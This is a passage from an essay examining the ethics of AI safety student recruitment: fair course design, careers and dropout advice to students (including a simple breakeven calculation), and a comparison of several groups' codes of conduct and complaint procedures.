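| 7 | The list of objections | Goes through what remains, and collects anonymous conclusions |

The list of objections is meant to prevent what happened to Alice. Each meeting starts with the objections from the week before, and the leader either answers them or writes "no good answer yet". He may not build on a disputed claim as if everyone had accepted it, but he can say "suppose this step is right" and continue, so that a student who rejects the step can follow the discussion without pretending to agree.

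The week-seven meeting ends without a sign-up sheet or an announcement about a retreat. A few days later, everyone on the course, including those who stopped coming, gets the same email listing further courses, campus research projects and other societies, some unrelated to AI. The leader bases references on students' work, whatever they concluded, and those who don't continue are still welcome at the socials. He can also offer students who dropped out a free pizza for explaining why, an idea from *Bad Omens*, and have someone outside the group collect the answers.

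No one has tested a course like this against the usual kind. It would probably send fewer people to retreats, at least at first, and a funder who counts how many students go into AI safety careers would think it had done worse. Bob might still decide to work on AI safety, but he would have spent a week with someone who thinks that's a mistake, and he would have decided at home.

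## What may organisers say about degrees and careers?

An organiser can give a student bad advice without pressuring her. If she asks whether to study computer science, or whether to drop out and work on AI safety, his answer may affect her whole career. He is often a student himself and may never have had a full-time job. He needs to know which choices to leave to her, whose interests he is serving, and how likely she is to succeed.

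### The right to an open future

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Adults have a right to choose their own religion, work and way of life. A small child can't make these choices yet, but other people can violate her right to make them by closing them off before she grows up. Feinberg's example was a two-month-old's right to walk down the pavement. She can't walk yet, but anyone who cut off her legs would already be violating that right.

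Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust" because adults look after them on the child's behalf. According to *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), adults protect these rights partly against the child herself. This matters for AI outreach because a sixteen-year-old who leaves school to prevent a catastrophe would close off her own options, perhaps against her parents' wishes.

In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), Joseph Millum doubts that this right can settle hard cases. On the strongest reading, adults must keep open every choice the child might later have a right to make. Millum thinks Feinberg's argument leads to this reading, since nothing in it ranks one option above another. A mother who took a good job in another city would then wrong her son if his new school was adequate but had no music lessons. Millum also finds a gap in Feinberg's argument, because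 respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now, and a young child has no autonomous decision to respect.

He finds it more plausible that children are owed a reasonable range of options, but someone then has to argue for each option separately, and the phrase "open future" doesn't help with that. Some of those arguments are easy for organisers. Missing the exams that universities require closes many routes and takes years to repair, so no organiser should suggest it to a pupil. Giving up the school orchestra to read about AI closes very few routes.

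Millum argues that a child's right to an open future doesn't forbid anyone to change what she wants. Other people may influence an adult's preferences without violating her rights, so the same influence can't violate a child's rights in advance. The method can still be wrong. If a man goes off whisky because someone explained the evidence on alcohol and cancer, nobody has wronged him, but hypnotising him without his consent would wrong him. An organiser who convinces a seventeen-year-old by good arguments that AI safety matters most therefore hasn't taken away her open future. The objection to recruiting her has to rest on other things, such as how easily she defers to adults and what the organiser stands to gain.

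Once a student is an adult, the trust ends. Hannah, the first-year from the club fair, is 18 and may close off her own options. The organiser may not keep a job advertisement from her to protect the person she will be at 40. He still owes her honest arguments, and he should be as careful about the facts as he would have been a month before she turned 18, because a bad decision will harm her just as much.

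### Recruiters and careers advisers

A recruiter's interests and a student's often coincide, since neither wants the student in a job she can't do. Their interests diverge when few of the people who try will succeed. Suppose a field needs 100 good researchers, and 1,000 students give up other plans to try for it. If 100 succeed, the field may do very well, while the other 900 have lost a few years. A recruiter has reason to be pleased about the 100, but a careers adviser has to consider whether the student he is advising is likely to be one of them.

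Donors have put a lot of money into recruitment. The Anchorage Daily News reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy alone had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI, through research funding, scholarships, prize competitions and other projects.

Professional careers advisers work under different rules. Under *The Code of Ethics* of the Career Development Institute, a British body for careers advisers, members should be neutral and non-directive, and help clients make decisions in their own best interests. They must describe their training and experience accurately. If they can't be impartial, they must tell the client promptly.

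The last rule is the most useful for an organiser, who can hardly be neutral about AI. He could say, "I help run a group that wants more people in this field, and I'm a second-year, so please also ask someone who doesn't care what you choose." The Graduate Futures Institute's *Code of Ethics* sets a similar standard for university careers staff, who should declare conflicts of interest as soon as they arise. Neither code binds a student society, but a volunteer can follow both without training.

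*Part VII Careers education and guidance* of the Education Act 1997 requires state secondary schools in England to provide guidance that is independent and impartial, and that the person giving it believes will promote the pupils' best interests. "Independent" here only means that the person doesn't work for the school. A visiting organiser who hopes to recruit the class therefore counts as independent, but may well fail the other two requirements.

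Schools are responsible for meeting the standard in the Department for Education's *Careers guidance and access for education and training providers*. The May 2025 version tells them not to show bias towards any route. Their external sources, taken together, must cover the range of education and training, including apprenticeships. The department updated the guidance in June 2026, and *Updated careers guidance* (Cremona, 2026) describes the new version as clarifying the government's promise of work experience. A school can still invite a speaker who loves one career, as long as the rest of its programme covers the others.

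The duty doesn't apply to a summer camp or online course that teenagers join by themselves, even though its staff may be much more likely than a teacher to have a career in mind for them. The staff could at least direct English pupils to the National Careers Service, which gives free, impartial advice to anyone aged 13 or over.

A school careers adviser is impartial, but may never have heard of AI safety, or may recommend an office job without considering how AI will affect it. The organiser probably knows more about both subjects. A student is better off hearing from the adviser and the organiser than from only one of them, as long as she knows which one is impartial.

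### What the groups advise

Advice about AI careers goes out of date quickly. In 2024, 80,000 Hours replaced technical AI safety research with AI governance and policy at the top of its career ranking, according to *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025). A student who had chosen her degree to suit the old ranking would have seen it change before she graduated. The organisation was right to update its ranking if the evidence had changed, but first-years should be wary of specialising to fit any current ranking.

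The 2025 strategy advises university groups on what to do if AI will soon be able to do almost every job that people now do remotely. Human safety researchers would then be largely obsolete, so groups would have only a few years to train new ones. The strategy recommends concentrating on graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years. It suggests that students with technical skills who would need longer might go into governance instead.

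Focusing on governance is a sensible way for an organiser to use limited evenings, but it makes less sense as advice to a particular student, who might be good at mathematics and dislike policy. An organiser who suggests governance to a student should tell her that he is doing so because his own time is limited.

Commenters disagreed with parts of the strategy. One thought undergraduates would often look more promising than graduate students over two years, because people with little experience had produced some of the best work in AI safety. Another regretted much of the time they had spent starting a college club, which had left less time to learn to do the work itself. Organisers should mention that risk when they ask a first-year to help run the group.

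Yixiong and Parv (2025), organisers at Georgia Tech, advised groups in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* to aim for both first-years and graduate students. First-years often haven't decided what to do, and one who is convinced can help run the group for several years. Graduate students are better qualified and will "apply to whatever jobs you shove in front of them". But a good first-year needs at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, so the group planned to advertise less to undergraduates and spend less time training new ones. It kept its introductory fellowship, which is cheap to run and brings in new organisers.

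These are all reasons a first-year might be useful to the group. Being undecided makes her easier to recruit, but it also means she has more to gain from looking at several careers before she picks one. A good adviser would encourage her to do that, even if she then spent the spring on geology instead of with the group.

Many students are already reconsidering their subjects without prompting from campaigners. *استطلاع كلية "كينغز"* (2026), from the Arabic news site Arab 48, reports on a King's College London survey of 1,000 British university students. In it, 78% said they would still choose to go to university, though 30% of them would pick a different subject. An organiser can tell such students which subjects people in AI safety use, but should also admit that nobody knows which degrees will be worth most in ten years.

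### Who is leaving university?

Some people who leave university because of AI do so because AI companies offer them a great deal of money. Huxiu's Chinese feature *模型一代* (roughly "the model generation", 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 students, teachers and people in the industry. One of the writer's former roommates left an American doctorate in 2026 for a large Silicon Valley company that pays him more than a million dollars a year. He thought this was a lot until he asked around, found that others were earning several times as much, and felt he had done badly.

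Computing power attracts people too. According to Huxiu, interns in university laboratories could use eight graphics cards, the chips on which developers train AI, while interns at big companies could use 80. One doctoral student thought the dropout rate among people around him had risen from 30% to nearly 50%, but an impression from one circle of friends can't show what is happening across universities. Many of the young people the writer met also sincerely believed they were changing the world, but the article doesn't present them as motivated by fear of extinction.

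Others leave because they think there is little time left to prevent a catastrophe. A commenter on the Georgia Tech post wrote that three students at the University of Chicago had dropped out, and described those who leave as the students most serious about having an impact if timelines are short. The commenter didn't say what the three did next or how they view their decision. This is very little evidence, and an organiser who describes dropouts as the most serious students also implies that those who stay are less serious.

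Anyone who offers the two kinds of leaver as examples to a first-year should distinguish between them. A doctoral student who leaves for a company normally has a first degree, years of training and a signed contract, and Hannah has none of these.

Believing the catastrophe argument doesn't oblige a student to leave their degree. The University of Toronto's economics newsletter profiled Joseph Kostousov, who learned about the subject in his last year of school and found it urgent, partly because some experts were predicting a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. As a second-year economics student, he founded the Toronto AI Safety Initiative to look into it further.

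### What are her chances?

The best account of what happens to ordinary members comes from Lucy and Josh, who founded UBC AI Safety at the University of British Columbia and ran programmes for more than 50 participants in their first academic year. They know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and several more who are applying for jobs, internships or training. They guess that the group helped cause at least some of these careers, but can't tell how many of the seven would have gone into AI safety anyway.

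Telling a newcomer that one participant in seven gets a job in the field doesn't show her how joining would affect the chances of someone like her. People who joined because they already wanted such a career are more likely both to finish the course and to find work.

Josh started the group partly because he was convinced that students put so little thought into their careers that strong arguments about AI would redirect many of them. He tested this by asking participants in the technical course whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The answers hardly changed between the first session, when 22 people responded, and the last, when 16 did. When the group offered short research projects, nobody finished one during the first attempt, and only two people came to the second.

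This disappointed Josh, who thought the chance of extinction within a decade was at least 10%, but it may be good news about the students. They kept coming to the sessions, heard the arguments, and mostly didn't make major changes to their lives after seven weeks. The numbers were small and the answers anonymous, so it is impossible to tell whether any individual changed her mind.

Newcomers can also get a false idea of their chances from the people they meet. At Georgia Tech, over 90% of active members had taken the fellowship, but fewer than 20% of those who took it became active members. A first-year who asks the organisers how they got started will repeatedly hear about the fellowship, but only from people who went on to become active members.

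Getting into a campus course is fairly easy. The British Columbia group accepted 32 of 58 applicants for its first introductory course and 15 of 26 for a more technical one. Georgia Tech received more than 160 applications for its fellowship in 2024–25 and ran 16 groups of six to eight students, so most applicants probably got a place. But the following autumn it turned away most undergraduate applicants to the technical version.

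Getting into a research programme or fellowship is harder. Kairos's SPAR programme has become very competitive, and the Chicago commenter thought that even an impressive first-year with no research experience had a fairly low chance of getting in. When Lucy and Josh wrote their account, a couple of people from their technical course were interested in applying for AI safety fellowships, but the founders hadn't heard of any acceptances. An organiser who recommends a programme should ask it how many people applied last year and how many got in, then tell the student the numbers or that the programme wouldn't share them.

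### A calculation for Hannah

Hannah has three years of her degree left and wonders whether she could do more about AI by leaving now. She can use a simple calculation to see what she would have to believe to conclude that she could, though it won't settle the question.

Let D be the number of years of study she has left, and H the number of years from now in which her work can still matter. If she graduates first, she has H − D years of work, and each counts as one unit of output. If she leaves now, she has all H years, but produces an average of only q units in each, because she may be less skilled or find it harder to get hired. Leaving yields more if qH is greater than H − D. Dividing both sides by H gives:

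q > 1 − D/H

The table shows how large q has to be for Hannah, and for a student with only one year left.

| Years in which work can matter (H) | Three years of study left | One year of study left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

If work can matter for only four more years, Hannah would need to produce a quarter as much per year as she would with a degree for leaving to match graduating. If it can matter for 30 years, she would need to produce nine-tenths as much. If it can matter for three years or fewer, any useful work she did after leaving would beat graduating, because she would graduate too late for her work to matter.

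Experts disagree about H, with forecasts of when AI will outperform people ranging from a few years to many decades. An organiser who tells Hannah that leaving is obviously right has usually assumed a small H without saying so. He should state that assumption and show her the other rows.

It is also easy to overestimate q, because it is an average over all the years since she left, including any she spends learning or looking for work. Suppose she needs two years to become useful, the minimum that Yixiong and Parv gave for a good first-year. With H at four, she would have to work at half a graduate's rate for the remaining two years to break even. The Chicago commenter thought it took at least three years to get from beginner to a good research organisation. In that case she would start work at the same time as if she had stayed, but without the degree, and leaving would gain her nothing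 unless the degree would have made her worse at the work. Kairos's estimate of five to nine months is much more encouraging, but it applies to the most promising people on its programmes.

Hannah doesn't know H. Suppose she thinks that four years and 30 years are equally likely. Leaving then gives her an average of 17q units, while graduating gives her either one unit or 27, an average of 14. Leaving is therefore better only if q is above 14/17, or about 0.82. Averaging the two thresholds would give about 0.58, which is too low because the long future contains far more years of work and should count for more.

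Someone with short timelines could fairly reply that a year of work is worth more when there are only four left. If each of those years is worth five times as much as a year in the longer future, the threshold falls to 0.64. That would justify leaving for some people, though probably not for a first-year with no offer. The Chicago commenter argued similarly that even people who expect AI to arrive soon should often plan for a future of five years or more, because a student group can have the most influence in that case. The commenter admitted giving short timelines a much lower probability than most organisers did, which may have made the argument more attractive.

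The formula gives no value to Hannah's years at university except as preparation. She might do useful research or campaigning while she is enrolled, which would raise the threshold for leaving. The formula also measures only her contribution to AI safety, so it leaves out whether she likes her degree, wants to live near her friends, or would be miserable working alone in a rented room. If she leaves, she may owe fees or lose a scholarship. If she is studying abroad, her visa may depend on her enrolment. If she is ill, her health insurance or counselling may depend on it too. An organiser can't put numbers on these for her, and shouldn't treat them as excuses when she brings them up.

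### Dropping out or taking leave

A student who wants to try the work can often ask for a leave of absence, which lets her pause her studies for a term or a year without losing her place. Harvard College has published an account by a student who took a break and came back, and who hadn't known beforehand that this was possible. The student recommends starting with the resident dean and the offices for student affairs, financial aid and international students.

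Taking leave is much safer than dropping out because Hannah doesn't know q until she has tried the work. Suppose H is ten. If she stays, she produces seven units of output. If she drops out and q turns out to be only 0.2, she produces two. But if she takes a year's leave, discovers this and goes back, she produces 6.2, only 0.8 units less than if she had stayed. If the work goes well, she can still decide not to return.

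Taking leave also has drawbacks. A student's friends will graduate before her, her course may change, and some students who mean to return never do. Universities also set their own limits on how long a student can be away. Someone with a signed offer and plenty of savings may reasonably decide to drop out instead, and an adult doesn't need an organiser's permission.

Smaller experiments are also possible. A summer programme takes up none of Hannah's term time. Lucy spent part of her final year at British Columbia on a full-time AI safety fellowship in London, while the other organisers took over some of her work.

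If Hannah tells an organiser that she is thinking of leaving university, he can ask whether she has an offer, how long the money would last, and what she would do if the work ended after six months. He should send her to the university's advisers before she signs anything, and offer to put her in touch with both someone who regrets leaving and someone who is glad they left. If she takes a leave of absence, she should get her return deadline and funding terms in writing.

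## Which codes have organisers adopted, and what do they leave out?

PauseAI, AI Safety South Africa and a Dutch effective altruism group have adopted codes that deal mostly with harassment and abuse, and much less with what speakers tell young people or ask of them. No rule in these codes would require an organiser to send Hannah to her university's advisers before she leaves her degree, so whether he does depends on what he thinks is right.

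The documents also differ in how binding they are. A group can hold its members to a code it has adopted, but organisers are free to ignore advice from an outside body or a proposal on a forum.

### PauseAI's rules on minors

PauseAI has adopted a *Safeguarding Protocol* with detailed rules for minors, covering its protests, meet-ups, retreats and online spaces. Minors, including 17-year-olds, need written consent from a parent or guardian to attend any in-person event. Adults should avoid being alone with a minor in an isolated place, and may not message or call a minor one-to-one unless a parent knows about it. PauseAI also forbids disappearing messages.

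Under PauseAI's protocol, one named person, the designated safeguarding contact, receives all concerns. That person or a deputy must be present at any event longer than a day, and must approve transport and sleeping arrangements before minors go to an overnight event. Organisers carry out a risk assessment before every event and set aside a quiet room. PauseAI promises to review the protocol every year and after any significant incident.

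The rules are looser on vetting and supervision. PauseAI leaves background checks to local organisers, who should find out what their country requires. It asks for "appropriate" supervision ratios but gives no number. Online, the ban on private messages works only if adults know who is a minor, and the protocol includes no step for finding out. A volunteer could message a 14-year-old privately on Discord for weeks without realising this broke the rule.

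PauseAI's consent form covers attendance, photographs, an emergency contact and medical information. Like Imperial College London's list, it omits the content of the event.

PauseAI also sets no standard for how its members present the risk to minors. A chapter leader who describes human extinction in gruesome detail to a group of 15-year-olds, or gives them only the most alarming estimate, breaks no rule in the protocol. This is a serious omission for a group that exists largely to tell people about extinction. The protocol comes closest to a rule where it lists signs of distress, fear or sudden changes in behaviour as possible safeguarding concerns, so a volunteer who noticed a frightened teenager after a talk would have grounds to report it. But PauseAI's main remedies, which include warnings, suspensions and bans, are meant for people who mistreat others, so they are little help when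 a teenager is frightened by a talk that the speaker gave just as PauseAI wanted.

### Two groups that mention motives and pressure

AI Safety South Africa's *Code of Conduct*, dated March 2026, asks members to form views based on evidence "rather than social pressure", to recognise the limits of their knowledge and to avoid oversimplifying. This is good advice, but it makes the person forming the view responsible for following it. Organisers have no matching duty to make independent thinking easier, even when they put a newcomer who is the only doubter on a retreat with 29 people who agree with each other.

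Other parts of the code could make it harder. In a passage about romance, the group told members that their responsibility was to help each other have the greatest possible impact in AI safety. That is awkward to read for someone who is starting to think she would prefer another field, such as geology. Members also had to avoid activities that could compromise the group's reputation, and the code made no exception for honest criticism.

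By default, all the group's spaces followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what someone said but not who said it. The rule suits officials who want to speak freely. Taken literally, it would stop a 17-year-old from telling her mother which organiser had urged her to leave school. The code contains no rules on minors, so its drafters probably never considered this.

The Cape Institute for Safe AI's *Code of Conduct*, updated on 5 September 2026, replaced this code six months later. It covers both the institute and AI Safety South Africa, which is now a network and volunteer group supported by the institute's operations team. The institute, a registered non-profit, takes responsibility for both, so a student with a complaint knows which legal body has to answer it. Curiosity and compassion now head the list of values, in place of "holding complexity" and "good vibes".

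The new introduction also makes it easier for a first-year to work out that the organisers hope she will contribute to making AI safer. In March they described their mission as building "an impactful AI safety ecosystem" through relationships and community. In September they said they run courses, reading groups and fellowships to help people contribute to that work.

EA Eindhoven, a Dutch effective altruism group, promises in its *Code of Conduct*, last edited in June 2023, to "discourage shame and guilt as motivators". It recommends sustainable and positive ways of encouraging people to do good, and wants members to discuss careers and degrees without making anyone feel inferior. The group wrote the code for effective altruism in general, but the rule on shame and guilt suits AI safety well, because a recruiter who believes the catastrophe argument can easily suggest that a student who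 studies something else is letting people die.

The rule doesn't mention fear or urgency, and an organiser can pressure someone heavily without making them feel guilty. Bob, the aimless student in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, was won over by excitement and the prospect of friends.

### What the Centre for Effective Altruism advised

The Centre for Effective Altruism (2021) asked anyone running or planning a school programme on effective altruism, longtermism or rationality to tell its community health team. Organisers could fill in a one-minute form or write to Catherine Low, who had managed SHIC's school workshops. The Centre thought outreach to school pupils might be very promising, but acknowledged that it carried risks that were rarer or absent with university students and adults. It wanted to track and reduce these risks, but didn't think they normally justified significantly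 changing, delaying or scaling down a project.

That view is defensible for a short workshop like SHIC's, where a teacher is responsible for the class, but much harder to defend for a residential camp, where some precautions require changing or delaying the plan. If the background checks haven't come back by July, for example, the camp should wait or find other staff. CFAR's account of what went wrong at ESPR was already public by then, so the Centre had a recent example of a camp that should have changed its plans.

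The Centre later added a note that its capacity to advise might be limited as time passed, but that it still wanted to hear about projects. An organiser who fills in the form today may get little help.

A separate, undated document, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *For Group Organisers*, has a more cautious tone. The community health team wrote that people should take the risk of something going wrong with a minor "very seriously", and that it was working on safeguarding advice. In the meantime it offered to check the adults involved against its "ask first" list, which it uses to warn event organisers, employers and grant-makers about people who have caused problems before.

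Such a check is useful, but it finds only people whom someone in the movement has already reported. It misses criminal convictions and expulsions from unrelated clubs, and it might well have missed the man who helped at ESPR.

Messinger (2022) gave more specific advice for camps in *What should all camps for high schoolers have?*, a set of checklists mainly for people with little experience of directing summer camps. A combined version, *What should all camps for HSers have all in one place*, puts legal and safety matters first and calls most of them "absolutely crucial". It lists panic attacks, homesickness, bullying and a student wanting to leave early among the things that can go wrong. It also has a heading for clarity of purpose and transparency, which PauseAI's protocol lacks.

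Messinger's advice on age comes from practical experience. She recommends admitting a narrower range of ages, especially in the United Kingdom, where some students at a camp may be old enough to drink and others are not. Older students may resent the rules, and a wider range makes romances across a large age gap more likely. A camp that has good reason to mix ages should warn the older students beforehand that the same rules apply to them.

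More surprisingly, she ranks hiring as important for a camp's success but "not crucial for core safety". ESPR's trouble began with its choice of a helper, so this ranking makes sense only if the camp vets people separately as part of its legal and safety work.

### What camps and courses tell parents

ESPR now takes students aged 16 to 19 for ten days, and its FAQ includes a section for parents. A staff member meets every minor at the airport, and some staff are certified in first aid and crisis intervention. With about 30 students and a dozen staff, ESPR has one adult for every two or three students, far more than the one for every ten that Imperial cites as a recommended minimum for teenagers. But extra staff make a camp safer only if they are suitable, and the FAQ doesn't mention background checks or rules on private contact with students.

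ESPR discloses that it receives funding from Carina Initiatives, the philanthropy that also funds Leaf and Non-Trivial. The team behind ESPR runs a second camp, more focused on AI, for students aged 16 to 21, the kind of age range Messinger warns about.

Leaf assured potential donors that its courses had produced "No major disasters!" and that it takes safeguarding and wellbeing seriously. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, a review of Leaf's early programmes, would tell a parent more. It reports anecdotal evidence that some of the feared risks of outreach to school pupils, such as "overwhelmingness", had materialised "to some extent". This is weak evidence of harm, and AI was only part of what Leaf taught, but it comes from a review of an organiser's own work, where it is tempting to omit such findings. A parent would still need to know who vets the mentors and what the mentors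 do when a student feels overwhelmed.

In *Non-Trivial Fellowship*, Non-Trivial's founder, McIntyre, announced an eight-week online programme for 14- to 20-year-olds. Participants would receive a $500 scholarship and compete for up to $30,000 in prizes. He promised to judge projects on progress, promise and presentation, so students wouldn't have to agree with anyone about AI to win. Meeting online makes drinking less of a concern, but a 14-year-old and a 20-year-old in the same cohort can still exchange private messages.

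Non-Trivial seems to disclose its aims better than most organisers. *The road you might want to take*, an essay by someone who discovered effective altruism when unsure what to do after school, praises Non-Trivial's page explaining its motives and its relationship to the movement. The essayist still worries that teenagers on these programmes will find the promise of such a community very hard to resist. Even students who know what the organisers want can be too lonely or uncertain to turn down the community.

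The Oxford AI Safety Initiative links to a code of conduct from its events calendar, which also lists pub socials, pizza picnics and drop-in sessions on applying for summer programmes. The calendar is a good place for the code because students can read it before they decide to come. The group's *About* page lists introducing new talent, mainly Oxford students, to the field as one of its purposes, so a student who looks the group up can tell that it recruits.

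### Proposals for better arguments

Codes of conduct mostly ignore whether newcomers hear good arguments, a question that a writer in the effective altruism community took up in 2023. Many people who run AI safety groups aren't experts. They may repeat a compelling argument without noticing its flaws, or quote a survey without adding that experts disagree widely. They may also say that advanced AI will inevitably seek power, although that claim depends on disputed assumptions about how the systems work. Participants who skim the reading and defer to the leader can end up believing the conclusion without understanding the reasoning behind it.

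The writer made seven suggestions:

- Organisers should prefer arguments grounded in present-day AI. They should write each argument out in detail, look at it sceptically and check it with someone who knows machine learning.
- Groups should do the reading during meetings, so that participants understand it better.
- Groups could offer workshops on clear thinking, but shouldn't use them to make people more receptive to unconventional ideas.
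- Leaders should check that participants understand an argument, for example by asking someone to summarise it, and that they can make a strong case for or against it.
- Organisers shouldn't hold conversations with the goal of persuading people. They should put the effort into helping motivated people apply for opportunities.
- Leaders should invite disagreement and explore it, while still pushing back on bad ideas.
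- Groups should stay in touch with the wider machine-learning community, for example by going to its events.

Most of these take little effort, and a group could start next week. Asking students to argue both sides is particularly useful because it quickly shows whether they have understood an argument or only accepted it. The suggestion to stop persuading students and only help the keen ones would change far more, because groups like Georgia Tech's rely on one-to-one conversations to change students' career plans. But the students who seem most motivated after a few weeks may be the ones who were easiest to convince, so an organiser who followed this suggestion could still send Bob to a summer programme and not Alice.

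The writer's reasons concerned the field more than the listener, namely that bad arguments lead to useless research, fail to persuade machine-learning experts and put off careful thinkers. The writer also listed some reasons why good reasoning might matter less, including that people who think hard about the arguments may end up confused and do nothing useful. That is a loss for the field, but doing nothing yet may be quite sensible for an 18-year-old who has heard a difficult argument for six weeks and still doesn't know what to make of it.

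There is little sign that organisers have adopted the proposals as a set. AI Safety South Africa's line about evidence and social pressure comes closest to them in spirit, but the group credited other sources, mainly effective altruism groups in four places and the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team. When organisers voted on outreach in 2024, they still disagreed about how much to mention doom.

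### Six matters compared

A blank cell in this table means that the document has no rule or advice on the matter.

| Document | Status | Abuse prevention | Parental consent | Expert disagreement | Disclosure of aims | Pressure | Career advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, protocol and general code | Adopted | Named contact, limits on private contact, sanctions | Written, for in-person events | Members should disagree constructively | | Coercion and isolation are safeguarding concerns | |
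| AI Safety South Africa, March 2026 | Adopted, since replaced | Ban on harassment, four ways to report it | | Members should take different views seriously | | Members should rely on evidence, not social pressure | |
| EA Eindhoven, 2023 | Adopted | Ban on harassment, three ways to report it | | Members should disagree respectfully | | Discourages shame and guilt | Nobody should feel inferior over a degree or career |
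| Centre for Effective Altruism, note to organisers | Advisory | Checks against the "ask first" list | | | | | |
| 2023 proposals | Proposed | | | Participants should be able to argue for or against | | Organisers shouldn't aim to persuade | Organisers should help motivated people apply |

None of the five documents requires organisers to tell newcomers that the group hopes to recruit them, though some groups do so on their websites. The adopted codes' entries on disagreement cover only how members treat each other, so a speaker could follow all of them and still tell a class that every serious expert expects disaster.

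Groups probably write rules mostly in response to complaints. Someone harassed at a party knows she was wronged and may report it. A student who saw only one survey figure doesn't know there were others, so she won't think to complain.

### A code for campus evangelists

Christian student groups have faced the problem of sincere persuaders for much longer than AI groups have. An evangelist who thinks a student's soul is in danger has at least as strong a motive to press her as an organiser who thinks AI may kill her. InterVarsity Christian Fellowship, which runs student groups at universities across the United States, issued *A Code of Ethics for the Christian Evangelist* in the 1980s, when many American parents worried about cults on campus.

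The evangelists who follow this code openly want converts, but accept that this goal doesn't justify every method. They reject false advertising and appeals that bypass a person's critical faculties, crowd out reason with emotion, play on psychological weaknesses, damage family relationships or disguise what conversion involves. They say who they are and what they want, and affirm the person's right to look at other beliefs and choose one of those instead.

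InterVarsity's code is strong on disclosure and pressure, where the AI groups' codes are weakest, and it places the duties on the persuader. Its rules are easy to apply to AI groups. An organiser who describes a career in AI safety without mentioning how few applicants get into the research programmes is like a recruiter who hides what conversion involves. The rule about families would help a 17-year-old whose parents think the subject is silly, because an organiser who followed it wouldn't encourage her to look down on them.

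The restrictions don't depend on whether the organiser or the evangelist is right. Both think they are, though the organiser might dislike the comparison because he thinks his argument rests on evidence and the evangelist's on faith.

PauseAI's protocol protects minors far better than InterVarsity's code, which has no consent forms or rules on private messages. InterVarsity's code relies on evangelists to admonish colleagues who break it, so a student who felt manipulated would depend on another evangelist noticing.

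### What happens to a complaint

Suppose a retreat leader tells a 17-year-old, in front of the other participants, that finishing her degree would be selfish, and she wants to complain.

At PauseAI, a minor who is being harmed, or anyone who witnesses it, can email the safeguarding contact, who should promptly acknowledge the report, assess the immediate risk and keep a confidential record. If she tells a chapter leader instead, he must pass it on even if she asks him not to, because she is a minor. The contact can keep her and the person she complained about apart while looking into the complaint. The outcome can range from an informal chat to a permanent ban or a referral to the authorities. She may bring someone to support her, and PauseAI forbids retaliation against people who complain in good faith.

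This is a good procedure unless her complaint is about the safeguarding contact or a senior leader. In that case PauseAI directs her to an external adviser or board member, but in 2026 it still listed that person as "to be confirmed". The same entry appears in PauseAI's *Code of Conduct*. Both documents require an independent route to be available at all times, so PauseAI was failing to meet its own standard. It could fix this by finding one willing person and adding their name.

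AI Safety South Africa had already named such a person in its March code. A member could also write to an internal contact, go to the executive director or fill in a form, anonymously if she preferred. If she gave her name, whoever handled the report would discuss the next steps with her before acting. The appeals process was weaker. A member punished by the group could appeal only to the executive director, who might have helped decide the punishment, and the code offered no appeal to someone whose complaint had led to no action.

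EA Eindhoven's members can go to its board, use an anonymous form that the board reads, or contact the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre is separate from the board but belongs to the same movement. It may not be independent enough, given that CFAR's own complaints panel advised against banning the man from ESPR.

Even a fair investigator might be unable to do much about the leader at the retreat, because it is unclear whether he broke a rule. AI Safety South Africa listed independent thought among its values, separately from the behaviour it didn't tolerate, such as harassment, threats and intimidation. EA Eindhoven "strictly" prohibits harassment but only discourages shame. PauseAI treats coercion as a safeguarding concern, but one unkind remark about a degree probably isn't coercion. Any of the three groups could speak to him privately, but a warning would be harder to justify,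 and harder still if he had shown a misleading slide instead.

The girl's parents might be more willing to complain than she is. PauseAI needs their signature before she can attend, but doesn't require the consent form to include the safeguarding contact's address. None of the three groups promises to publish how many complaints it receives or what it does about them, so outsiders who hear of no complaints in a year can't tell whether the organisers behaved well or nobody felt able to object.
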